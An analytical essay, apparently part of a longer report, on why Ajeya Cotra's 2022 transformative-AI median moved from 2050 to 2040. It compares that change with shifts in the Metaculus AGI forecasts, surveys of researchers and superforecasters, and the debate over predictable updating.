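Gato has less effect on Cotra's model because it was about 250,000 times smaller than her central estimate for a brain-sized model, and most of its tasks were short. Combining those tasks in one network mattered for the weak AGI question, which requires a single system to pass a list of tests, but Cotra's model has no such requirement.

Evidence about longer tasks came in 2026, when Astral Codex Ten described AI systems as able to do most tasks that take a person seconds, progressing through tasks that take hours, and about to reach tasks that take a full day. This looks more like the generalisation the commenter had asked for, although effective horizon length concerns how long a system must wait for feedback during training, not how long a task it can complete.

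## What moved Ajeya Cotra's median from 2050 to 2040

In the biological anchors model, the results of spring 2022 make the forecast date later or leave it unchanged, but Cotra's own median moved ten years earlier. In her post of 2 August 2022, she gave seven reasons for the change, roughly in order of importance, and two reasons for later dates. She described them as fairly gradual changes to her thinking over two years. Most of the seven concern her own reasoning more than anything AI laboratories had done.

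### The old and new probabilities

| Chance of transformative AI | Date in 2020 | Date in August 2022 | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 35% | not given | 2036 | |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 | 14 |

Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, and she used these two figures to work out how strong her reasons were in total. Her odds rose from 0.18 (0.15/0.85) to 0.54 (0.35/0.65), a factor of 3.05. By Bayes' rule, this means that what she had seen and worked out since 2020 was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it does not. For 2050, her probability rose from 50% to 60%, which gives a ratio of only 1.5.

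A ratio of three is not very large. Three independent reasons would be enough to reach it if each were 1.45 times as likely in a world with early transformative AI as in one without it.

Readers noticed that Cotra's new probabilities were uneven: 10% before 2026, only 5% in the next four years, and 20% in the six years after that. One commenter suggested moving the 10% date to 2027 or 2028. Cotra agreed that the 2026 figure looked a bit too high, but said such intuitions were likely to change from day to day.

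The drop in yearly probability after 2040 drew a more serious objection. Cotra's numbers give an average of 3.75 percentage points per year from 2036 to 2040, then 1 point per year until 2050. If transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, they would imply only a 20% chance of it arriving in the next ten years, which the commenter thought much too low. Cotra replied that AI was in a spending boom. Training budgets were still small, so companies could raise them quickly, and the chance of success would rise quickly too. By the 2040s or 2050s, companies would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that Cotra would have to be quite sure the slowdown came right around 2040.

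The worked example for the 2020 model gives some support to both. Effective computation grows by about 0.42 orders of magnitude a year until 2040, then by an average of about 0.18 a year over the next decade, because algorithms stop improving and budgets reach their ceiling. If transformative AI is equally likely to need any of the next few orders of magnitude, the yearly chance of it arriving should fall from 3.75 percentage points to about 1.6. The probability by 2050 would then be about 66%, a little above Cotra's 60%.

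The new dates made little difference to how her employer spent its money. They were in theory a reason to move money to AI from other causes, such as biological risks, but the foundation had already wanted to spend more on AI than it could, because it lacked the staff to find and evaluate enough grants.

### A lower bar for transformative AI

Cotra's most important reason was that AI might transform the economy before it could do most kinds of work. In 2020, she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, particularly scientific research, and so add the equivalent of a huge number of scientists, whose discoveries would speed up growth. By 2022, she thought automating most AI research and engineering would probably be enough, because the resulting systems would develop better AI, which could then automate the rest of science. She was still forecasting the tenfold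 rise in economic growth that she had described to Filan in May 2021.

She illustrated the effect with round numbers. If human researchers would need ten years to get from some point to an AI that can do science, then having AI at that point that made their field ten times faster would cut the time to one year.

A model that automates only AI development should also take less computation to train. It can be smaller because one field is easier to automate than all of them. Cotra also thought AI development was unusually well suited to training with a short horizon. Models can learn from a great deal of public code, and companies could add their private code and recordings of their engineers' keystrokes. Most of the reasoning behind a program is visible in the program, whereas a biology paper leaves out much of the thinking and experimentation that led to it.

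One commenter objected that this argument treats human labour as the main limit on AI research, when researchers often lack computing power even for small experiments and depend on it heavily for work on the largest models. If researchers spent half of Cotra's ten years waiting for computers, doing the rest of the work ten times faster would still leave a total of five and a half years. The commenter granted that labour limits chip design and the specialised software for large training runs, but said that models have less public material to learn those from.

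Another commenter doubted how much an automated researcher would find. A program can search through small changes to a network's design, because the options are clear and easy to test, but it might soon use up the easy improvements. The commenter asked for evidence that these improvements would cut costs by a factor of ten or more, roughly the reduction needed to move on to longer horizons.

A third found it odd that Cotra did not expect a sudden jump from discovering some "deep core of intelligence", since the ability to automate AI research sounded like such a core. Cotra replied that coding models already helped researchers a little and would take over more and more of the work. She thought this could happen quickly, but did not expect a long quiet period before "something snaps into place".

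Her reply addresses the objection about a sudden jump but not the one about computing power. The second objection reduces the effect of the lower bar but doesn't reverse it, since five and a half years is still less than ten. Later forecasters built the question into their models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how Davidson and Epoch AI each kept the biological anchors method for estimating the training requirement, but also divided AI research into many tasks that AI could automate. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* weighs the feedback from AI doing research against diminishing returns, which occur because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

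### Less need for efficient learning

The second reason follows from the first. In 2020, Cotra thought that a transformative model would need to learn new skills efficiently, as a person can learn a hard video game or a new branch of mathematics. To train this ability directly, developers would have a model learn many unfamiliar skills from scratch. Each skill would count as one data point and might take hours to learn, which raised her median estimate of the effective horizon to several hours.

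Cotra came to think that the first transformative models probably wouldn't need to be trained to learn efficiently. A model that wrote code much like the code it had trained on could speed up AI research enormously even if it learned slowly, and more efficient learners could come afterwards. She had seen little evidence since 2020 that training models to learn efficiently took less compute than she had thought.

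She explicitly rejected two results that other people cited as evidence of efficient learning. Language models can pick up a pattern, such as translating from English into French, from a few examples. But a bilingual person would see that pattern almost at once, so the task says little about skills that take a person hours. The other was EfficientZero, a system that worked out how Atari games behave from about two hours of play. Cotra thought the fair comparison was with how long a person takes to see what is going on in the game, perhaps 15 to 60 seconds. (A commenter thought this unfair in turn, because that person has spent years watching objects move and collide.)

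Cotra would have been more impressed by a model that trained on many video games and then learned to play a new one decently within a few hours, or by one that did well on language tasks after reading only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. PaLM did neither. Her view of learning from examples is closer to Rohin Shah's than to that of the commenter who wanted to move weight to the lifetime anchor.

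### "GPT-N" as an anchor of its own

Third, Cotra separated out the possibility that developers could reach transformative AI by scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. She called this "GPT-N", after a future successor to GPT-3. Under this scenario, developers might well train the model to predict text and then train it further with rewards for good behaviour, but the second stage would need far less data, so the total computation would be close to what text prediction alone requires.

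The short-horizon anchor nearly covered this case, but the middle of its range was about 32 seconds, while a language model's horizon is about one second. A GPT-N of the same size would therefore need about 32 times less computation. In the worked example, this moves the short horizon's crossing date from 2035 to about 2031. Cotra had considered this possibility in 2020, but it seemed more important after she lowered her bar for transformative AI.

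### Investment and progress

The 2020 model extended past trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms, and Cotra admitted she hadn't thought much about them. Her fourth reason was that these trends depend on how much people invest in research. If AI products make a lot of money, companies will spend more on developing chips and algorithms, and both should improve faster. AI systems that are not yet transformative might also do some of the research, which would add to the effective workforce faster than hiring could.

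Cotra credited Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes on the long-term future of AI, with raising this point, and Tom Davidson with the research that developed it. She also thanked Shulman for discussions behind her first two reasons. A wiki page, *Ajeya Cotra*, includes a passage in which Scott Alexander also attributes part of her shift to Davidson's work. The reasons at the top of her list seem to have come from arguments with colleagues, and little from experimental results.

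### No wall, and two surprising benchmarks

In 2020, Cotra had assumed an 80% chance that the machine-learning methods of the time would produce a transformative model if developers used a large but not astronomical amount of computation. This was the combined weight of the five anchors other than evolution. Larger models kept improving over the next two years. Progress could have stalled, so this raised her confidence, but only modestly because she had expected it.

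Even if the 80% had become certainty, her median would have moved only from 2050 to about 2046. Every probability in the forecast would have risen by a quarter, so the new median would fall where the old probability was 40%, assuming a straight line between her figures for 2036 and 2050. But two good years can't justify certainty. If methods that were going to fail had an even chance of visibly failing by 2022, the 80% would rise to 89%, and the median would move about two years earlier.

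The sixth factor was a set of benchmark results. The biological anchors model gave Cotra little idea of what AI would be able to do in the next few years. She compared the problem to asking how good a mouse would be at coding if people had bred mice for it for millennia. She would have deferred to good forecasters for near-term predictions, and in 2022 they turned out to have been too cautious.

The forecasts came from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned through the forecasting platform Hypermind. He published them in August 2021. Forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. The best score on MATH, a set of competition problems that also appears in Barnett and Besiroglu's bet, was 6.9% at the time. Forecasters expected it to reach 21% by 2023, 31% by 2024 and 52% by 2025. Steinhardt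 already found this surprisingly fast, and said he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that got more than half the problems right.

By 30 June 2022 the best score was 50.3%. AI had made nearly four years of expected progress in less than one.

On MMLU, the set of academic questions used in the strong AGI question, forecasters had expected a score of 57% by that day, but the actual score was 68%. Both results were far in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Results on the other two benchmarks, which test how well models classify deliberately altered images and recognize actions in videos, were closer to the forecasts.

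Part of the surprise may have come from the contest's software. One forecaster, commenting on *AI Forecasting One Year In*, Steinhardt's review of the results, recalled that Hypermind limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Without that limit, the forecaster saw a 40% chance that the MMLU score would have fallen inside their 90% range, though the MATH score would very likely still have been above theirs. Steinhardt wrote in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that he and other experts he talked to had also underestimated progress.

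These benchmarks are the clearest link between the results of spring 2022 and Cotra's earlier date. The MMLU score came from Chinchilla, and the MATH score came from Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific and mathematical text. Cotra said the results should shorten her timelines by some amount, but she was unsure how much and thought she might be giving them too little weight. The commenter who had stressed computing power was less impressed, because both records came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with massive computation.

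### The price of computation

Cotra's seventh reason corrects a mistake. She had estimated that a dollar bought 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP in 2020, and by 2022 she thought the true figure had been nearly ten times higher. Three factors made up the difference:

- She had used a chip from an older generation, and its replacement gave about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar.
- She had used the public rental price, and large companies paid about 2.5 times less.
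- She had assumed that training used a third of a chip's full speed, and developers were now getting about half, a factor of 1.5.

Multiplied together, these come to 9.4. The first two were mostly errors in the 2020 figure, while the third partly reflects later improvements.

Cotra kept the rate of improvement at a doubling every two and a half years, and Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* supports about the same rate. In the worked example, multiplying the starting figure by 9.4 moves dates in the 2030s a little over two years earlier and moves the medium horizon's 2043 crossing about three and a half years earlier.

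Cotra did not simply raise her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress. A commenter asked why not, since data more recent than Hernandez and Brown's suggested a halving time of about a year. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged that the 2020 forecasts of spending and computation per dollar had been close, but that algorithms had improved by about 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%. Cotra's fourth reason was right about the direction of the error, but she did not have a figure for its size.

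### Reasons for later dates

Chinchilla is also among the reasons for a later date, because it raised the amount of data a brain-sized model would need, as in Finnveden's recalculation. One commenter worried that the data might not exist. The 2020 report's median model needed 22 trillion data points, while one estimate put all publicly available text at about 3.2 trillion tokens. Another commenter replied that researchers had not yet tried hard to use less data, because until Chinchilla they had not needed to.

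Her other reason for a later date was that companies had made less commercial use of language models than she had expected. As examples, Cotra mentioned assistants that write emails or do simple shopping, and coding assistants that people liked more than OpenAI's Codex. Either the models were less capable than they seemed, or turning a capable model into something economically useful was harder than she had thought. A commenter suggested that large technology companies were holding back because they feared a scandal. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later, and this argument for later dates soon looked weak.

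Cotra thought the reasons for shorter timelines were much stronger than these two overall.

### How much each kind of reason could explain

Cotra ranked her reasons but did not say how much each one moved her median. The table sorts them by where they came from. "Reflection" means she could have reached the conclusion from what people already knew in 2020.

| Reason, in Cotra's order | Kind | Possible effect |
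|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research is enough | Reflection | Smaller model, shorter horizon |
| Efficient learning may be unnecessary | Reflection | Horizon falls from hours towards seconds |
| GPT-N as a separate anchor | Reflection | 32 times less computation than the middle of the short horizon |
| Investment speeds up progress | Reflection, with new research by Davidson | Faster trends, size unknown |
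| Scaling did not hit a wall | New evidence | Median about 2 years earlier, 4 at most |
| Fast progress on MATH and MMLU | New evidence | Earlier, size unknown |
| More computation per dollar in 2020 | Correction | About 2 to 3.5 years earlier |
| *Chinchilla's data requirement* | New evidence | Later, by 4.5 years or more in the model |
| *Few commercial uses* | New evidence | Somewhat later |

Reflection alone could account for the whole ten years. Several hours is roughly 10,000 seconds, so shortening the horizon from several hours to a language model's one second would cut the compute requirement by a factor of about 10,000. In the worked example, a cut by a factor of a little over 5,000 moves the date ten years earlier. Cotra shifted only part of her probability to the shorter horizon, so the actual effect was smaller. But she also expected a smaller model and faster trends, which would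 move the date earlier still.

The corrected price of computation could explain between a quarter and a third of the change. It would raise Cotra's old 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 to about 21%, which multiplies the odds by 1.5. Her full update multiplied them by three.

New evidence probably explains the least of the change. Cotra ranked the benchmark results just above the corrected price, so if she gave that correction its full effect, she presumably thought the benchmarks justified moving her median at least two years earlier. Adding two years because progress had not stalled gives about four. Even the smallest estimate of the delay implied by Chinchilla would cancel that. These sums are rough because her ranking is approximate and several of the reasons overlap. She may also have given Chinchilla less weight in her overall view than it has in the model, and then the new evidence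 from 2020 to 2022 would have moved her median a few years earlier. Most of the ten years would still have to come from reconsidering what transformative AI requires and from correcting an old price.

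## Which moved first, and whether one influenced the other

By publication date, the Metaculus forecasters moved first. Their forecast date for weak AGI moved earlier in April 2022 and again around Gato's release in May, and Cotra announced her new median on 2 August. She may have changed her mind well before the announcement, so this order is only limited evidence that she followed the forecasters. She wrote that her views had changed fairly gradually over two years and that no sharp change had prompted the post. She wrote it because it seemed a good time to take stock and a couple of people had asked for her views.

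### When Cotra's median moved

In May 2021, Cotra told Filan that her median was "about 2050", which she had rounded from a model output of 2053 (a year later than the usual figure). Either her estimate had barely changed by then or she was repeating the published number out of habit. If it had barely changed, nearly all of the change took place in the next fifteen months, and the Metaculus forecasts fell during the last four of those.

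If Cotra's median had moved at a steady pace from May 2021, it would have been around 2042 on 12 April 2022, when Leong saw the Metaculus date for weakly general AI at 2036. She would have made three quarters of her change before the Metaculus forecast dropped sharply. There is no evidence that her pace was steady, but it could have been, so the order of publication is weak evidence of which forecast moved first.

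Two of her reasons can be roughly dated. Her fourth, that investment and automation speed up progress, drew on Tom Davidson's research at the same foundation. In a reply to Yudkowsky's (2025) *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, an engineer who had worked on Davidson's report wrote that the basic model and argument had been in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. Cotra could therefore have known the argument four months before the Metaculus date fell. The other reason, the surprising benchmark results, came much later, because the forecasting contest's first deadline was 30 June 2022. She gave no dates for her three most important reasons, which are about ideas.

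The Metaculus dates also lag behind people's opinions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander quotes a comment by Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI and also forecast on Metaculus. Kokotajlo had not updated his AGI forecast for almost two years when he returned to it in April and May 2022. His timelines were already short by then, mostly because he had tried to model the question seriously after joining OpenAI. The community date did not reflect that opinion until he updated his forecast that spring.

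So the crowd's forecast changed first in public. Whose minds changed first is unknown.

### Who reran the model

Cotra's August post gives corrected inputs and personal probabilities, but she did not publish a new run of the 2020 model with her new median. The year before, she had told Filan that she was burned out on the report and really not sure when, if ever, she would finish it.

Other people reran the biological anchors model. *Draft report on AI timelines* linked the model to Elicit, a forecasting tool that let readers see one another's estimates of the inputs. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, put in its superforecasters' estimates of chip prices, spending and algorithmic progress, and left the anchors unchanged. Hadshar reports that this gave a 35% chance of being able to afford a transformative model by 2070 and a 60% chance by 2100, which puts the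 median at about 2080. Davidson's extended version of the model had a median of 2043. According to Astral Codex Ten, the date became 2030 when John Crox put measured trends from 2020 to 2025 into that version.

Much the same model gives dates fifty years apart depending on the inputs people choose, so Cotra could hold almost any median for which she could find inputs.

### From the model to the forecasters

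Metaculus forecasters had plenty of chances to hear about the model. Yudkowsky attacked it on 1 December 2021 in a long essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, and Karnofsky published a reply on 23 December. Alexander then explained the dispute on Astral Codex Ten, seven weeks before Leong noticed the fall. *Bio Anchors*, an index to the blog, dates Alexander's post to 23 February 2022.

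Moving towards the model's median would have made the Metaculus dates later, though. The weak AGI date was 2032 in the second half of 2020, when Cotra published a median of about 2050, and it moved to 2047 over the following year. Alexander thought the forecasters had added those years back "for approximately no reason". Cotra's report is a possible reason, although none of the forecasters he quotes mentions it. By 2022, the model's influence would have kept the date near 2050, so it can't explain the fall to 2033.

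Yudkowsky's essay, by contrast, favoured earlier dates. He distrusted the anchors and thought that if existing methods would not produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. He gave no year, admitting only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. If the essay had persuaded many forecasters, the Metaculus dates should have moved earlier that winter. But the strong date was still 2052 in February, which also counts against Gwern's suspicion that it began to fall in December. The essay could have contributed to the weak date's slow decline of about five years between October and March.

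The model's defenders did not try very hard to talk anyone out of an early date. Karnofsky wrote that someone who expected AI soon for unrelated reasons would find no argument in the report for changing their mind. Alexander said he did "not make an update of literally zero" after reading it.

Most of the Metaculus commenters Alexander quoted attributed the April fall to PaLM. One wrote that Google could now turn its money into smarter AI almost automatically, without waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Another said that the recent results were predictable but still removed uncertainty, because they confirmed a plausible scaling law that earlier papers had predicted. A top-100 forecaster on the site thought the community had been wildly out of line with the field before the fall and perhaps still was. None of them cites Cotra or the essay against her, but Alexander quotes only a handful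 of comments.

The first two comments come close to a premise of Cotra's model. She had assumed since 2020, with 80% confidence, that developers could reach transformative AI by applying much more computation to existing methods. A forecaster who came to believe something like this because of PaLM had good reason to shorten their timeline a lot. Cotra had much less reason to shorten hers, because her model already included the assumption.

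The direct evidence that some forecasters deferred to Cotra comes from the tournament, after her August post. Hadshar reports that one team thought it might be wise, without strong arguments to the contrary, to "defer somewhat" to people who had studied the matter so closely. The team wrote that Cotra and Ray Kurzweil had spent a lot of time on the question and that the Metaculus community had a solid track record of accuracy. On Metaculus, the strong date moved from 2036 in July to 2043 in September, so if Cotra's announcement affected the crowd at all, it didn't bring that date forward.

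### From the forecasters to Cotra

Cotra did not give the Metaculus date as a reason for her change, but she remarked that very short timelines had become much more common on LessWrong and in parts of the machine-learning community since 2020. She attributed most of her updates to "thinking about things more and talking about them with people" rather than to events in the world, so it matters whom she was talking to.

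Cotra saw biases in both directions in her own forecasting. A large change would make people doubt the judgement behind her earlier numbers, so she had a motive to move slowly and hope that the old view would turn out right. Meanwhile, most of her friends had a gut feeling that AI was coming soon, a belief that helped to justify having built their careers around its risks. For two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and very rarely that they were too early, although she thought nearly everyone outside her circle, including most economists and machine-learning researchers, would have called them too early. She admitted that she was less curious about their objections than she should be. She also spent far more time picturing fast AI progress than slow.

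One-sided criticism can shift an estimate even if the person judges every argument fairly. If there are ten good arguments for earlier dates and ten for later ones, someone who hears nine of the first kind and two of the second will move her estimate earlier. Cotra did not accept everything she heard, and she explicitly rejected two popular pieces of evidence for efficient learning. She thought her new median might put her near the middle of the people she spent most time with, or might still be later than theirs.

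Others also faced pressure from her employer, Open Philanthropy. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's thread, a researcher whose group the foundation had funded recalled that one of the foundation's staff had refused to tell him their view on something, for fear that grantees would adapt their beliefs to the foundation's. The researcher thought that some communities deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy and that the LessWrong community deferred heavily to Yudkowsky. Both, he wrote, "tend to underestimate how much deference they are doing".

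Kokotajlo influenced both forecasts, and he could do so without either forecast influencing the other. Cotra thanked him for discussions of what short-horizon training could look like, which helped persuade her that a transformative model might not need to learn efficiently. He was also among the people who entered new forecasts on Metaculus in April and May. Because Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, his counted heavily until others arrived.

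### Social pressure or one wrong input

In a February 2026 Astral Codex Ten post looking back at the model, Alexander blamed its late date mainly on one input, algorithmic progress. A reader suggested that social pressure might have more or less settled the answer in advance, so that if Cotra had entered a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable again. As evidence, the reader cited her 2022 change, which went in the same direction as opinion around her, and saw no clear reason why it should have if it came from thinking and talking. The reader suspected Cotra of the motivated thinking that most people do, not of deceit, and granted that she had moved before ChatGPT caused the largest shift in opinion.

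Alexander replied that Cotra had little choice. Hernandez and Brown's paper was the only real study of the speed of algorithmic progress at the time, and her other inputs had turned out roughly correct. She had openly rounded the paper's rate down, but rounding it up would still have produced a date far too late. The reader answered that her 2022 post lists about five changes that shorten the timeline, none of which simply raises the rate of algorithmic progress. In 2020, a reasonable version of the model could therefore have given an earlier date.

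The worked example for the 2020 model gives some support to both. Its medium-horizon requirement becomes affordable in 2043, with algorithms halving the requirement every two years until they reach Cotra's limit of a 1,000-fold saving. The table changes only those two assumptions:

| Requirement halves every | Limit on the total saving | Year affordable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years (Cotra) | 1,000 times | 2043 |
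| 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 1,000 times | 2043 |
| 2 years | None | 2042 |
| 16 months | None | 2039 |
| 7.6 months (the threefold yearly gain that Astral Codex Ten reports) | None | 2032 |

Alexander is right that the one available study could not have produced a date near 2030. But in this example the faster rate has no effect unless the limit is also removed, and Cotra had almost no evidence for the limit. The reader had this sort of freedom in mind, although using it here would have moved the date by only four years.

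Cotra also compared her result with other forecasts, which could have discouraged an unusual answer. She told Filan that she would have worried if her result had differed greatly from those of two simpler approaches, one based on how long researchers had been trying to build AGI and the other on the long-run history of economic growth. Such checks catch mistakes, but they also make a forecaster more likely to revise a surprising result than a familiar one.

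On the other hand, the foundation's reports gave different dates rather than all settling on one respectable one. According to the researcher who replied to Yudkowsky, the report based on simple priors had a considerably later median than Cotra's, and Davidson's had a considerably earlier one. Another participant in that discussion remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by people close to the foundation, who wanted to take short timelines seriously but keep this private because they feared that openness would draw others into AI without convincing them of the danger. If the memory is accurate, some people's public dates may have been more cautious than their private ones. But the talk was two years before Cotra's report, and the memory does not show that she hid or changed anything.

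The wrong input explains the 2020 number better than social pressure does. People can check that explanation, and Crox's recalculation with measured trends gave 2030. Social pressure could explain almost any date after the fact, and even the reader who raised it called it "worryingly difficult to properly falsify". Social pressure has more support as an explanation of the 2022 change, because Cotra reported hearing criticism from mostly one side.

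### Other people who saw the same results

If the results of spring 2022 justified moving a forecast by ten years, other informed people should have moved theirs too. The best comparison is Katja Grace's survey of machine-learning researchers. In 2016 she asked 352 of them when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When she repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and a mostly new group of 740 people, the median was 2059.

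A two-year change over six years is tiny and may be noise. In 2016 Grace also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which is much the same question, and the median answer was 2138. Researchers whose answers depend so heavily on the wording probably don't have a settled date in mind that news could change.

The surveyed researchers also kept poor track of AI progress. In 2022 they expected a program capable of winning the World Series of Poker to arrive in 2027, but the judges Alexander consulted agreed that one had reached that level in 2019. About three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT reached five of its milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. Their steady forecasts are therefore weak evidence that PaLM and Gato were unimportant. They do show that publishing a striking result is not enough to change a profession's forecasts,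 even when its members are well placed to understand it.

The superforecasters in the tournament paid closer attention. They worked on their forecasts from June to October 2022, and in their teams' notes they mentioned Gato, the fall in the Metaculus dates and Cotra's new median. Their median date for AI passing the tournament's own list of tests was still 2060, compared with 2028 and 2040 for Metaculus's weak and strong lists.

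The notes show how the same evidence could lead to such different dates. One team wrote that Gato had already shown that a single system could do diverse tasks, but doubted that anybody would set out to combine exactly the four abilities in the question, so forecasters might have to wait for a much more powerful system that happened to have them all. Gato had removed that doubt for David Johnston on the weak question. Another team attributed its internal disagreement to how much history its members considered. Those who extrapolated from the models of the past year or two expected AI within a decade, while others gave more weight to some 75 years of failed optimistic predictions.

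| Group | Earlier median | Later median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weak AGI question | October 2042 (around March 2022) | 2028 (October 2022) | The Decoder; Hadshar |
| Metaculus, strong AGI question | 2052 (February 2022) | 2040 (October 2022) | Astral Codex Ten; Hadshar |
| Cotra | About 2050 (May 2021) | 2040 (August 2022) | Filan; Cotra |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2061 (2016) | 2059 (summer 2022) | Alexander; Hadshar |
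| Tournament superforecasters | None | 2060 (October 2022) | Hadshar |
| Tournament AI experts | None | 2046 (October 2022) | Hadshar |
| Samotsvety | None | About 2042 (January 2023) | Hadshar |

Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with strong records. It gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and the median in the table assumes that the probability rises in a straight line between those dates. The team made its forecast after ChatGPT's release, and its definition requires a system that can pass for a highly capable human with access to experts. The tournament's nine AI experts are too few to support strong conclusions about their field.

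Only the machine-learning researchers, among the groups compared here with Metaculus and Cotra, have medians from both before and after the spring, so these figures don't show whether the superforecasters or Samotsvety changed their forecasts. A superforecaster median of 2060 could reflect a large shift from an even later date. The comparison does show that careful people could know about PaLM, Gato and Chinchilla and still expect advanced AI decades later than the Metaculus community did.

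### Evidence, influence or a shared community

Judging by the reasons they gave, which only partly overlap, new evidence explains the Metaculus forecasters' shift much better than it explains Cotra's. The Metaculus comments are mostly about PaLM and Gato, while Cotra ranked continued progress and surprising benchmarks fifth and sixth of her seven reasons. Alexander counted four reasons in her post, and only about one and a half of them came down to language models being more impressive than expected.

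Cotra's August post came too late to cause the April and May falls in Metaculus's forecast dates, and her 2020 model pointed towards later dates. Metaculus forecasters could have influenced her, but the only evidence is that their dates fell before she published and that she remarked in general terms that short timelines were becoming common.

The third possibility is that both forecasts came from people who read and argued with one another. If so, we would expect insiders to reach similar dates for different reasons, and outsiders not to change theirs. A reader of Cotra's August post wrote that Cotra, researchers at Yudkowsky's institute and Metaculus forecasters argued about timelines in very different ways but tended to name quite similar median years. The reader found all the arguments inconclusive and thought everyone could easily be wrong at once. The machine-learning researchers, most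 of whom were outsiders, barely changed their forecasts.

Discussion during the tournament did not consistently bring forecasters' dates for advanced AI closer together. Over four months, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, but the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

A shared community is the best single explanation of why both forecasts moved in the same direction within about a year, but it doesn't explain why the Metaculus dates moved earlier in those particular weeks. Kokotajlo wrote that people often change their forecasts because they have thought the arguments through, but that they tend to do this around splashy events, which prompt them to revisit their timelines and discuss them with others. So PaLM and Gato could have started many such discussions without being the reason for every change that resulted.

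That account fits the Metaculus forecasters well but Cotra less well, because she described a gradual change and had been thinking about AI throughout. Dated notes of her median from the winter of 2021–22 would help show whether it applies to her. If her median was already in the early 2040s by March, the April alarm and the Metaculus fall had little to do with her change. If it was still near 2050, most of the change she described as gradual over two years happened in the same few months as everyone else's.

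## Whether the change should have come earlier

If PaLM and Gato mainly prompted people to revisit arguments they already knew, the Metaculus forecasters could have revisited them sooner. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained on 18 April 2022 that being a slightly better forecaster means watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" years after you did. He wondered whether predicting what the Metaculus date would be in three years might give a saner forecast than the date itself. On 12 May, the day of Gato's release, he wrote that people seemed to need strange inputs to reach conclusions they could have worked out earlier, and that he had not changed his own view. Jotto999's post quotes both remarks in full and criticises them.

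### When a revision is predictable

The complaint rests on a rule of probability. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she gives AGI a 50% chance by 2042 and is sure that next year's news will raise this to 60%, she should say 60% now.

The rule allows one direction to be more likely than the other. If her forecast is 50%, she can expect a 70% chance of moving up to 60%, as long as she also expects a 30% chance of falling to about 27%, because 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 27 is about 50.

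A median date can also drift predictably without breaking the rule. Suppose AGI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year. The median is then 13.5 years away, since 0.95<sup>13.5</sup> is about 0.5. If a year passes without AGI, the median is still 13.5 years away, so the date has moved one year later. The forecaster could predict this shift with 95% confidence, and the 5% chance that AGI arrives that year offsets it.

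This exception can't explain the weak date's shift before 2022. Between August 2020 and October 2021, the date moved 15 years, from 2032 to 2047. A constant yearly chance would have moved it by little more than one year. For a shift that large, forecasters would have had to cut the yearly chance from almost 6% to under 3%.

A forecast's median can move later more quickly when more of its probability is in the near future, but still not this fast. In the weak forecast of 20 April 2022, the 75th percentile was 12 years after the median. If the 2020 forecast had a similar shape, forecasters would have had to see a 50% chance of AGI within those 14 months for its absence alone to move the median 12 years later.

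So the forecasters changed their minds or different people were forecasting, and by April 2022 the date was back at 2032. We can test whether this was too much movement. If a forecaster obeys the rule, the squares of all her changes in the probability of an event add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time she learns the answer, where p is her starting probability. Starting from 50%, that is 0.25. Assuming a constant chance each year, the forecast dates for weak AGI imply that the probability of it arriving by 2032 went from 50% to about 25% and back, which gives 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125. The community therefore made half the movement expected over about 12 years in 20 months, and ended where it had started. A single history can exceed the average by luck, but this one looks too jumpy.

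Yudkowsky had described a different fault, in which people move gradually towards a conclusion they should have reached at once. The weak date fits his description from October 2021 onwards, when nearly every reading is earlier than the last. But somebody who had bet in August 2020 that the date would move earlier would have been losing for more than a year.

### The replies to Yudkowsky

Jotto999's main objection was that Yudkowsky had published no forecasts to compare with the ones he mocked. A track record requires enough numerical forecasts, made in advance on clearly defined questions, to rule out luck. Without these, Yudkowsky resembled a financial pundit who always warns of a recession and takes credit whenever the market falls. Yudkowsky had explained earlier that he thought naming particular years harmed clear thinking, and that he feared his stated probabilities would be worse than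 his intuitions.

In the discussion of the post, Yudkowsky claimed that his April question about what the forecast would be in three years had implied that the date would move again. He counted this as a success because the date moved within a month. One reader replied that if it had not moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question.

Another commenter thought the prediction was too easy to deserve credit, because finding a neglected forecast that is obviously wrong does not make someone a better forecaster in general. They gave an 80% chance that the strong date would move at least five years earlier at some point in the next three years, and an 85% chance that it would move at least five years later. Both soon happened. The strong date moved seven years later between July and September, and then came back to March 2038. The commenter agreed that Metaculus dates often move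 in predictable ways, but blamed this on a shortage of effort. Only 601 people had earned more than 1,000 points on the site, which takes very little forecasting, and these unpaid volunteers had thousands of questions to keep up to date.

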